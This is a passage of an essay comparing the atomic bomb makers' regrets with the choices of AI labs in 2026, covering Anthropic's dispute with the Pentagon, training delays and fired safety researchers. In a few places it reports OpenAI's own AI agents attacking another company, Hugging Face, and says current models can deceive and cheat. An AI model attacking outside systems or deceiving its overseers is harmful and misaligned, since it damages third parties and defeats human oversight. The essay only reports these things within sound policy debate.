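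When Compton passed the report to Stimson's office, he attached a note complaining that it ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, who made up the committee's scientific panel, then wrote a response to the report. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), dated 16 June, reported that scientists' opinions ranged from favouring a purely technical demonstration to favouring immediate military use. The panel was closer to the second view, because it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

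In less well-known parts of the document, the panel recommended that the government tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and ask how they could all cooperate. It also said that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems. That seems inconsistent with its main advice, since whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender was itself a political and military question.

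On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel about using the bomb and chose a war plant surrounded by other buildings as a target. According to Gosling, the panel's advice about telling allies was reduced to a suggestion that Truman mention the weapon at Potsdam.

Oppenheimer told Cahn in 1960 that the committee had made its recommendation before it asked the scientists, and had assumed they would agree. He was right about the order, since the committee reached its conclusion on 1 June and the scientists' advice is dated 16 June. But he had met the committee on 31 May, and he signed that advice. He was also right when he told Cahn, "It never was our decision, anyway," but he was responsible for the advice.

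In July, at Compton's request, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled scientists at the Chicago laboratory and counted 150 votes among five options (Daniels, 1945, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*).

| Option, in short | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way best brings prompt surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
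| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People on either side could quote this poll. Some 83 percent wanted a demonstration before full use or instead of it, which is far from what the panel had advised. But 87 percent chose an option that allowed full use in the end, and the other 13 percent would have ruled out military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan," was also the vaguest, because it could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people. Daniels left out the laboratory's Argonne site and its patent division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

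Szilard's petition also moved from opposing the bomb's use towards setting conditions on it. An early version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and received 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a covering letter, pointing out that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that American scientists could protest without risking their lives.

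Szilard then softened the text to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated 17 July and had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the peace terms in detail, and to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

The Allies published terms at Potsdam on 26 July, and Japan's government dismissed them. So the United States arguably met the petition's first condition, though the terms did not mention an atomic bomb or the emperor's future. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition* says that neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, so Truman could not have weighed the signers' arguments as they had asked.

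The army noted who had signed. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found lists from a later date that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates when their jobs ended. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The career fears that Rotblat described were therefore reasonable, but dissent did not ruin everyone. Glenn Seaborg, who signed the Franck Report, later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission for ten years.

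### What did Oppenheimer say to Truman?

Oppenheimer met Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945, hoping to interest him in international control of atomic energy. Truman asked when the Russians would have a bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he did not know, Truman said "Never."

At some point Oppenheimer also said something about blood on hands. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) traces the story's many versions. The two best sources come from Truman. In a 1946 memo to Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, he complained of a "cry baby" scientist who had wrung his hands and said there was blood on them. Later that year he told the story to the new Atomic Energy Commission, and its chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote it down that night. In this version Truman said he had told Oppenheimer that the blood was on Truman's own hands, and "to let me worry about that".

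Most of the colourful details of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman are doubtful. Acheson told the New York Times in 1969 that he was in the room and that Truman afterwards called Oppenheimer a damn fool, but Truman's appointment calendar lists only Oppenheimer and Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War. The handkerchief Truman supposedly offered Oppenheimer appears in books from 1969 and 1985, but in neither of Truman's own accounts from 1946. A much cruder version of Truman's insult spread online in 2023. It came from a book of quotations, in which Acheson's words had apparently been translated back into English from French.

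We can't be sure whose hands Oppenheimer meant. In the account by Nuel Davis, a biographer who interviewed him in the 1960s, Oppenheimer says "I feel we have blood on our hands", and Truman replies that it will all come out in the wash. "We" could mean the scientists, the government or the whole country. In another version, Oppenheimer was reporting how some atomic scientists felt. He sometimes attributed his own doubts to other people, so he may have said something like this and Truman may have taken it as a personal confession.

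The remark is good evidence that the deaths troubled Oppenheimer within three months of Hiroshima, but it doesn't show that he thought the United States should not have dropped the bomb. It also didn't help him politically. He had gone to ask for international control, and Truman remembered the hand-wringing. When Oppenheimer sent him a technical case against testing atomic bombs on ships at Bikini in May 1946, Truman forwarded the letter to Acheson with the "cry baby" memo attached.

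### The physicists' sin

*Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948) is the published version of the 1947 lecture in which Oppenheimer said that physicists had "known sin". He was more careful in the surrounding passage. He thought radar had probably done more than the atomic bomb to decide the war, but had not troubled physicists morally in the same way. The bomb, he said, had come straight from their laboratories and journals, and they had suggested, supported and built it. Immediately before the line about sin, he said that the weapons, "as they were in fact used", had mercilessly shown the inhumanity and evil of modern war.

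Readers at the time took the remark as an admission of guilt. Time's *Expiation* reported that science had frankly admitted its sense of guilt. In 1965, however, Oppenheimer told CBS that he had meant "the sin of pride", not the deaths, according to VoiceTube's transcript of the interview.

I think Oppenheimer was partly changing the meaning of his lecture, because the word "sin" came so soon after his comment on how the weapons were used. But the idea of pride was in the original too. In 1947 he was already saying that physicists bore a special responsibility because the bomb had been their idea. In 1965 he added that they should not feel entirely easy about having stepped out of the study of nature "to change the course of human history".

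Percy Bridgman, his old teacher at Harvard, rejected all of this. Longreads' *A Profile of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2023) quotes Bridgman's view that scientists find the facts that are in nature, and that there is "no sin connected with it". This argument may work for the discovery of fission, but it doesn't fit the bomb well, because scientists built the bomb rather than finding it in nature.

Oppenheimer wavered less about having built the bomb. Japan Today's *J. Robert Oppenheimer, father of the atomic bomb, visits post-war Japan* reports that a reporter in Tokyo asked him in September 1960 whether he felt any regret. He replied that the visit had not changed his anguish about his part in the history, nor had it "fully made me regret" his responsibility for the technical success. The word "fully" leaves room for some regret, but he clearly declined to disown the bomb.

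Oppenheimer's views on using the bomb are less clear. Seven months before the Tokyo visit, Cahn asked him whether he would have given different advice in 1945 if he had known more. Oppenheimer said that he and his colleagues had been "prisoners of the view" that Japan would not surrender without an invasion. He hadn't known that the Japanese had tried to negotiate through the Russians, or that their cabinet was divided. If he had known, he would at least have wanted a much clearer warning, and he thought he would have tried to get a negotiated peace without using the bomb.

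He also described a better demonstration than the one his panel had rejected. The Trinity test had destroyed its own tower and left little else to see, but the Americans could have set off a bomb over an evacuated industrial area. He thought the enormous light alone might have impressed an enemy ready to be impressed. He also said that even if everything the scientists then believed about Japan had been true, the Potsdam warning should not have been so vague that nobody left the target cities.

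AIP made the full transcript public in April 2026. *J. Robert Oppenheimer Oral Histories Still Spark Discussion to This Day* (Daniel, 2026) reports that Kai Bird, who co-wrote the standard biography of Oppenheimer, had not used the transcript and was surprised by the remark about a negotiated peace. Bird wondered what Oppenheimer had seen by 1960 that made him say it. No recording survives, and AIP's *Robert Oppenheimer on the Manhattan Project* warns that the typist did not always transcribe the answers correctly. But this answer runs for several connected sentences, so a typing error is unlikely to have created it.

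Five years later he sounded more willing to defend the decision. In CBS News' *Watch Oppenheimer discuss use of the atomic bomb in 1965 interview*, he calls ending the war this way "certainly cruel", but says leaders acted in good faith on the evidence they had, and that he isn't confident a better course was open. This does not quite contradict what he told Cahn, because he could have wanted to try for a negotiated peace without being confident it would work.

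Oppenheimer may also have apologized in private. Jiji Press' *Oppenheimer Apologized to Hibakusha A-Bomb Survivors* describes a 2015 video in which Yoko Teichler, an interpreter, recalls a private meeting between Oppenheimer and two Hiroshima survivors at Princeton in 1964. She says he wept and apologized profusely as soon as he met them. This is one person's account, given half a century later, and no record exists of a formal apology. But he may well have said something to survivors in private that he would not say to a reporter.

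### The cities, the hydrogen bomb and the lost chance

Frank Oppenheimer separated his regrets more clearly than his brother did. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the second part of *The Day after Trinity*, he says he can't feel he was wrong to work on the bomb, because the worry about fascism was valid. He thinks it would have been good to stop a little sooner, maybe after Germany surrendered. He is sure the United States should never have used the bomb on a city, and certainly not twice.

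Bethe remembered reacting to the news of Hiroshima first with fulfilment that the work had contributed to the war, then with shock at what they had done, and then with a conviction that it must not happen again. Wilson felt only shock. He said he was so sick that he thought he would vomit, and that he still felt overwhelmed more than thirty years later. He gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and never worked on nuclear weapons again.

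Bethe opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1950 but went back to help develop it after the Korean War began and Teller and Ulam found their design. He later said he still felt he had done the wrong thing. In 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, he called on scientists in all countries to stop work on new nuclear weapons. In a 1966 interview, extracted in AIP (2026), Oppenheimer recalled that Fermi was discontented with the "casualness" with which they had dealt with the hydrogen bomb question.

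Teller never regretted the hydrogen bomb, and argued for the rest of his life that it had helped keep the peace. But when Szilard asked for his support in July 1945, Teller wrote back that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things they were working on were so terrible that no protest could save their souls. He still declined to help, because he thought inventing the weapon gave scientists no special right to decide its use, and that using it in combat might convince people that another war would be fatal. By 1962 he had changed his mind about using it in combat. He wrote in *The Legacy of Hiroshima* that bombing Hiroshima without warning had been a mistake, and that the Americans should have set off a bomb high over Tokyo first.

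Much of the Oppenheimer brothers' disappointment came after the war. On the drive back from the Trinity test, Robert and an army general told each other that there would be no more wars, and people at Los Alamos drank to that for the next month or two. Frank recalled thinking that the bomb offered a fresh start, since nobody manufactured it yet and no company or armed service had an interest in keeping it. He said that within a few years everybody regarded it as just another weapon.

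In the 1960s an interviewer asked Oppenheimer about Senator Robert Kennedy's proposal for talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. "It's 20 years too late," he answered. "It should have been done the day after Trinity." In the same film he declines to say what American atomic policy should be, because he is no longer close enough to the facts. The government had revoked his clearance in 1954, which left him no chance to put the matter right himself. But at the time of Trinity, three weeks before Hiroshima, he was helping to prepare the bombs for use and had just advised against a demonstration, so the opportunity he regretted missing was partly his own.

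### Whose regrets do we know about?

These accounts come from perhaps a dozen people, nearly all of them physicists, out of a project that employed about half a million, so they do not show that most of the bomb's makers felt guilty. Many of the others had not known what they were making and had no decision to regret.

The physicists are not a random sample either. A troubled scientist has a reason to write a memoir or agree to an interview, and filmmakers and editors find him more interesting than a colleague who thought no more about the bomb. Several of these quotations come from a documentary about Oppenheimer's rise and fall, though it also includes Robert Krohn, another Los Alamos scientist, who recalls that troops waiting to invade Japan "were happy for the bomb, believe me". People who stayed in weapons work had fewer chances to speak freely, whatever they felt.

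Concern about the bomb's use was not confined to a few famous men. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, a little-known signer at Oak Ridge who later became a professor of microbiology, remembers meetings on the subject there and in Chicago, well before the Trinity test. But a signer's memoir can't show how many people at Oak Ridge refused to sign or were never asked.

Rotblat, Wilson, Feynman and Frank Oppenheimer were all speaking or writing 35 years or more after the war, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and that must have affected how they remembered 1945. The Chicago poll avoids this problem and includes people who never wrote a memoir, but it covers only one laboratory, which had largely finished its part of the work and had more time than Los Alamos to think about the consequences. The 150 people polled were asked what the government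 should do with the bomb, and nobody polled them again after Hiroshima to ask whether they were sorry they had helped to make it.

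## What do those regrets suggest for people building AI?

The regrets of the bomb's makers suggest that people building AI will lose control over much of its use, may carry on after their reasons for starting no longer apply, and need to raise any objections early. AI companies faced all of these problems in 2026 and handled some of them better than the Manhattan Project's scientists did, partly because they had more freedom to refuse.

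### Who decides how the military uses AI?

Oppenheimer could only advise on the use of the bomb, because the government owned it. Anthropic owns its AI model Claude, so it could refuse a customer, as it did with the Pentagon in February 2026.

The company had willingly supplied the military until then. Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

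Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The Pentagon threatened to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. It also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms from hostile countries, and to force the company to hand over an unrestricted Claude under the Defense Production Act. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

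Hegseth applied the label on 3 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said it would not affect the vast majority of customers and promised to fight it in court. Anthropic has since put its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel label under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the original label by two votes to one. The majority worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

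The Atlantic called the dispute "Dario Amodei's Oppenheimer Moment". If the comparison holds, the closest parallel is 1954, when the government shut Oppenheimer out on security grounds after he had disagreed with it about a weapon. Amodei has an advantage over Oppenheimer because he runs a rich company that can sue and has other customers.

Anthropic kept control of its own product but not of what the military does with AI. By the day of the deadline, Nolan reported, OpenAI and Musk's company xAI had already agreed to contracts that allowed all lawful uses. Altman told his staff that, in negotiations over classified work, OpenAI would seek the same two limits as Anthropic. Like Anthropic, a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 would have withheld their own work without stopping the bomb.

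The two limits also rest on different kinds of authority. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are too unreliable to run them, and the people who build a model are well placed to judge that. His objection to mass surveillance is political because, he argues, AI can assemble scattered public data into a picture of anyone's life and the law has not caught up. Many people would agree with him, but building Claude gives him no special right to decide, just as working on the bomb gave Oppenheimer's panel none in 1945.

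### Truman's side of the argument

Erik Torenberg, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks such decisions belong to the government. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) starts with the film's version of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman, in which the president says that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it.

He then imagines that a private company called McBombalds, which sells fast food and weapons, has built the bomb. Its boss, Oppenheimer, telephones Truman in mid-1945 and says the company will hold a demonstration in an uninhabited place, or supply a bomb that disarms itself near a city, but will not approve an attack on Japanese cities. McBombalds also keeps its own arsenal and the means to turn off the safety switch. Torenberg asks what Truman should do. He admits that the answer isn't obvious and that the American government will not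 always be the best steward of a new technology. But he thinks anyone who objects to the government having the final say must explain why somebody else deserves that power.

This argument is hard for Amodei to answer because he has compared AI with nuclear weapons himself. Someone who believes he may be building a superweapon can't treat it as ordinary private property. Amodei has partly conceded this by calling private control of AI dangerous and unstable.

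The thought experiment fits the real dispute less well. McBombalds has the only bomb in the world, so its refusal is a veto over the president. Anthropic was one of several suppliers, so the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon had also been using Claude under terms that included the limits before it demanded that Anthropic drop them. Congress is also part of the elected government, and it could settle the question with far more authority than either Hegseth or Amodei by passing a law on AI surveillance.

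The journalist Spencer Ackerman criticised Amodei from the other side. In *America Doesn’t Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, published in Forever Wars, he asks what Anthropic thought would happen when it went to work for the Pentagon. He thinks it should have worried before signing. He notes that Amodei never offered to walk away from the contract, accepted AI surveillance of foreigners, and did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. The American military had reportedly used Claude in its capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and Anthropic said it had never objected to any particular operation.

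Ackerman is right that the clash was foreseeable, but Anthropic had foreseen some of it, since it wrote limits on use into its terms. The scientists at Los Alamos had nothing similar. The episode suggests that a contract can give builders a say in how their work is used for as long as the customer is willing to honour it, and a reason to refuse when the customer is not.

A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai takes a more cynical view and reads the red lines as part of a safety story that strengthens Anthropic's market position. They may well have that effect, but they were expensive marketing if Anthropic's account of its losses is even roughly right. Anthropic is suing over those losses, however, so it has reason to stress them.

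Hassabis has had no such public fight. In an NPR interview, *'Infinity Machine' explores the journey of AI innovator Demis Hassabis* (Inskeep, 2026), Steve Inskeep asked Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, whether Hassabis was like Oppenheimer in doing the science and leaving arms control to somebody else. "Yes, exactly," Mallaby answered. He pointed out that countries did not agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, and hoped for a shorter wait with AI.

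The comparison is a little unfair to both men. Oppenheimer wrote much of the first plan for international control, and Hassabis has proposed an international laboratory and an inspection body. They are more alike in how little they could do to bring about international control. Oppenheimer died in 1967, a year before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed. Mallaby asked whether Hassabis's own preferences matter if Google is "effectively his overlord".

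### What would make an AI lab stop?

Most of the refugee physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Alsos mission found that Germany had no bomb, but the project continued. Judging whether the same could happen with AI requires asking what discovery would remove a lab's reason for building it.

OpenAI's original reason for existing has already partly gone. In 2015 Altman wanted to start a lab so that Google would not be the first to build advanced AI. Hassabis now leads Google's effort, and Amodei, a former OpenAI research leader, names him as a rival he trusts. OpenAI has other reasons to exist by now, but the Manhattan Project physicists also said they had other reasons to continue in the spring of 1945.

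Anthropic's reasons are harder to disprove. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that people can build it safely. The fear of China has more evidence behind it than the fear of a German bomb did in 1944, since Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can try. When Wilson's colleagues lost their original reason, they found another in a single meeting. If China fell far behind, Anthropic would still have the benefits as a reason to continue.

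Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". That is more than most companies have said, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion or who would examine it. The people who would have to reach it have built their careers on the opposite belief. Anthropic's safety policy is somewhat more specific, and requires the company to delay development in some circumstances if it has a lead over its rivals. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival that was close to success has never come into effect.

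A useful condition would be something people can observe, with a set date for checking it. If Wilson's group had agreed in early 1945 to meet again when Germany surrendered, its members would at least have had to argue for continuing. For an AI lab, the condition might be that outside evaluators can't rule out sabotage by its newest model, or that a rival country has agreed to inspections.

Anthropic came closest to this in November 2026, when it postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also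 moved more than 100 staff to safety work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The decision therefore has a date, although Anthropic will judge that progress itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, doubts that it will slow dangerous AI by much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, compared it with another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

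| Measure | What it would postpone | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research speeds up | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
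| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect, and all these figures are very uncertain. They also measure only time. Anthropic mainly wanted a safer and better guarded AI model, and six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

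This reflects a larger disagreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland and his colleagues think that would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so they want companies to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Companies would resume, slowly, only if China refused. The physicists had no such condition, set in advance, for when continuing would be justified.

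### How early is early enough?

Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle, but had to give a family reason. Hinton, who was 75 and famous when he left Google in 2023, was free to explain why. He said he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to think about the effect on Google, and added that Google had behaved responsibly.

Hinton's warning reached far more people than anything Rotblat said in 1944, but it came late. He had worked on neural networks for decades and at Google for ten years. When he spoke out, ChatGPT had been out for months and the companies were already racing. He could still influence governments and the public, but he no longer had any say in what a lab did.

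Staff who stay at a lab have more influence over its decisions than those who leave, but they also have more to lose. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

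The three deny it. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group OpenAI had brought in to investigate an attack by its own AI agents on another company, Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, according to the researchers' letter. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the researchers warn that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak".

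OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers could have mishandled OpenAI's secrets despite their concern for safety, and OpenAI could have had other motives for dismissing them even if they did. Rotblat had broken a security rule, and the head of intelligence used it to keep him quiet about something else. Either way, other OpenAI employees will have noticed that talking to an outside investigator can end in dismissal.

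Los Alamos scientists also had trouble finding out what their colleagues thought. Wilson didn't know that anybody had left. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind saw the same problem during the Pentagon dispute. In an open letter supporting Anthropic, they wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

In July 2026 a larger group signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that the world lacked the tools to slow AI deliberately. Szilard's petition had 70 signatures, whereas The AI Daily Brief reports over 1,100 for this letter, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared a coming explosion in AI ability to a "runaway nuclear chain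 reaction".

Two months later, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic quit with a public warning. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that within a couple of weeks Amodei published his first essay on slowing down, and that Altman and Musk backed it, as did Hassabis, more cautiously. The resignation may not have caused any of this, since Amodei had other reasons. But no such exchange between workers, managers and the public could have happened in 1945.

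In that first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that objectors can also be too early. He thinks the pause people called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. He says studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them.

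That is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about everything else. It resembles the case for postponing the debate about the bomb until after the test. Amodei also says that society must have a say in how people use AI and needs more time for public debate. Legislators could have used that time just as well in 2023, when the companies had fewer customers and much less money at stake.

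Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators who work inside each lab, with access much like an employee's, would make safety depend less on brave staff. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. Amodei's model is the officials who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who teaches media and politics at George Washington University, objects that this arrangement works only because the government can punish a bank that ignores the officials. An evaluator whom the company can ask to leave is in much the same position as the three researchers.

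### How an AI lab differs from Los Alamos

Unlike the atomic bomb, which was only a weapon, AI has many uses, including in medicine, so slowing it down also harms people. Amodei, who feels this personally, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. After Germany was beaten, few physicists had to worry that they would regret not building the bomb, except those who expected an invasion of Japan.

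A rough calculation shows how much the benefits matter. Counting only deaths among people alive now, a delay is worthwhile if

reduction in the risk × people the catastrophe would kill > people who die because the benefits come later

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would lead to 31 million more deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points if the catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people, or by nearly 4 points if it would kill one person in ten. Amodei puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce it. On his figures, a year's delay would probably save more lives than it lost, provided that rivals slowed down as well. If they didn't, a lab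 that delayed alone would give up a year of work and the risk might hardly change.

The people who built the bomb were at war, with people dying every day and a government that expected results. No law obliges anyone to train a larger model, so the head of an AI lab has less excuse for haste. Some lab heads still talk as if they were at war. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told Mallaby that the opposition had parked its tanks on DeepMind's front yard. Many scientists left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1945 because Japan had surrendered and the job was over, whereas an AI company always has another quarter's results to deliver and another model to train.

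Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, partly because it was unsure about starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway. This supports the inevitability argument, but it also shows that a lab can finish a model and choose not to release it, which the physicists could not do with the bomb.

Nobody got rich at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer drew a salary, and DuPont made a profit of one dollar from its work on the reactors. According to headlines on Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page in October 2026, the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders were worth $14 billion each, and this could double once the company sold its shares. The founders have promised to give 80 percent away, which at the lower figure would leave each of them $2.8 billion. Founders with that much at stake have a strong reason to believe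 that the work should continue. Some of Rotblat's colleagues said they stayed because they feared for their careers, which the founders have less need to do.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf observes elsewhere that Amodei's worry led him to ask everyone to slow down but not to postpone the sale.

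A slowdown can even benefit the leading lab. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of a temporary pause, a sceptical blogger replied in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that the company's revenue would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. After Amodei announced the training delay and the waiting period, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Investors may have been pleased about something else, but they clearly didn't expect the announcement to ruin the company. Labs can be more cautious if doing so causes them so little financial harm.

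The greatest advantage AI's builders have over the Manhattan Project's scientists is that they can argue in public. Szilard could not take his worries to a newspaper, but Amodei can publish an essay and have Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reply within three days. That reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to be safe, and so encourages others to join both races. But the labs keep their strongest models and much of their research to themselves, and outsiders learn about most accidents only when a company decides to report them.

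### Does it help to know how the story ended?

The makers of the bomb also knew some history. Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, the year before he thought of the chain reaction. The book frightened him into trying to keep his idea secret, but he still helped start the Manhattan Project. At the Trinity test, Oppenheimer thought of Alfred Nobel's vain hope that dynamite would end war, and he then hoped the bomb would end it.

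Amodei, who has read Rhodes and calls Oppenheimer a failure case, seems to have acted on some of the warnings. He set limits on military use before the quarrel, kept them despite the consequences, and delayed a model although no particular incident had forced him to. Altman also knows the history well. Axios reported that he called the attack on Hugging Face the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said on a podcast that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. Anthropic had also had similar incidents by then, though Amodei says they were less severe.

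None of this is good evidence that knowing the history made the difference. The attack was OpenAI's own, so the company had to respond, and Anthropic made its decision later, after everyone in the industry had seen what could happen. Amodei was also worried about AI's risks by 2016. Anxious people may be more likely to read books about the atomic bomb, and if so, anxiety explains both the reading and the caution.

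Torenberg, Ackerman and Amodei also take very different advice from the same story, and each finds in it something close to what he already believed. Torenberg concludes from Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman that builders should hand over what they have built. Ackerman concludes from Oppenheimer's example that Amodei should have thought harder before signing. Amodei concludes that nobody should be at the centre of everything, although he runs one of the most powerful companies in the world.

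Even Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project, could not promise to stay out if the same fear arose again. A lab that wants to do better than Los Alamos would be wise to write down the conditions that would make it stop, and appoint someone else to check for them, before it has a reason to ignore them.
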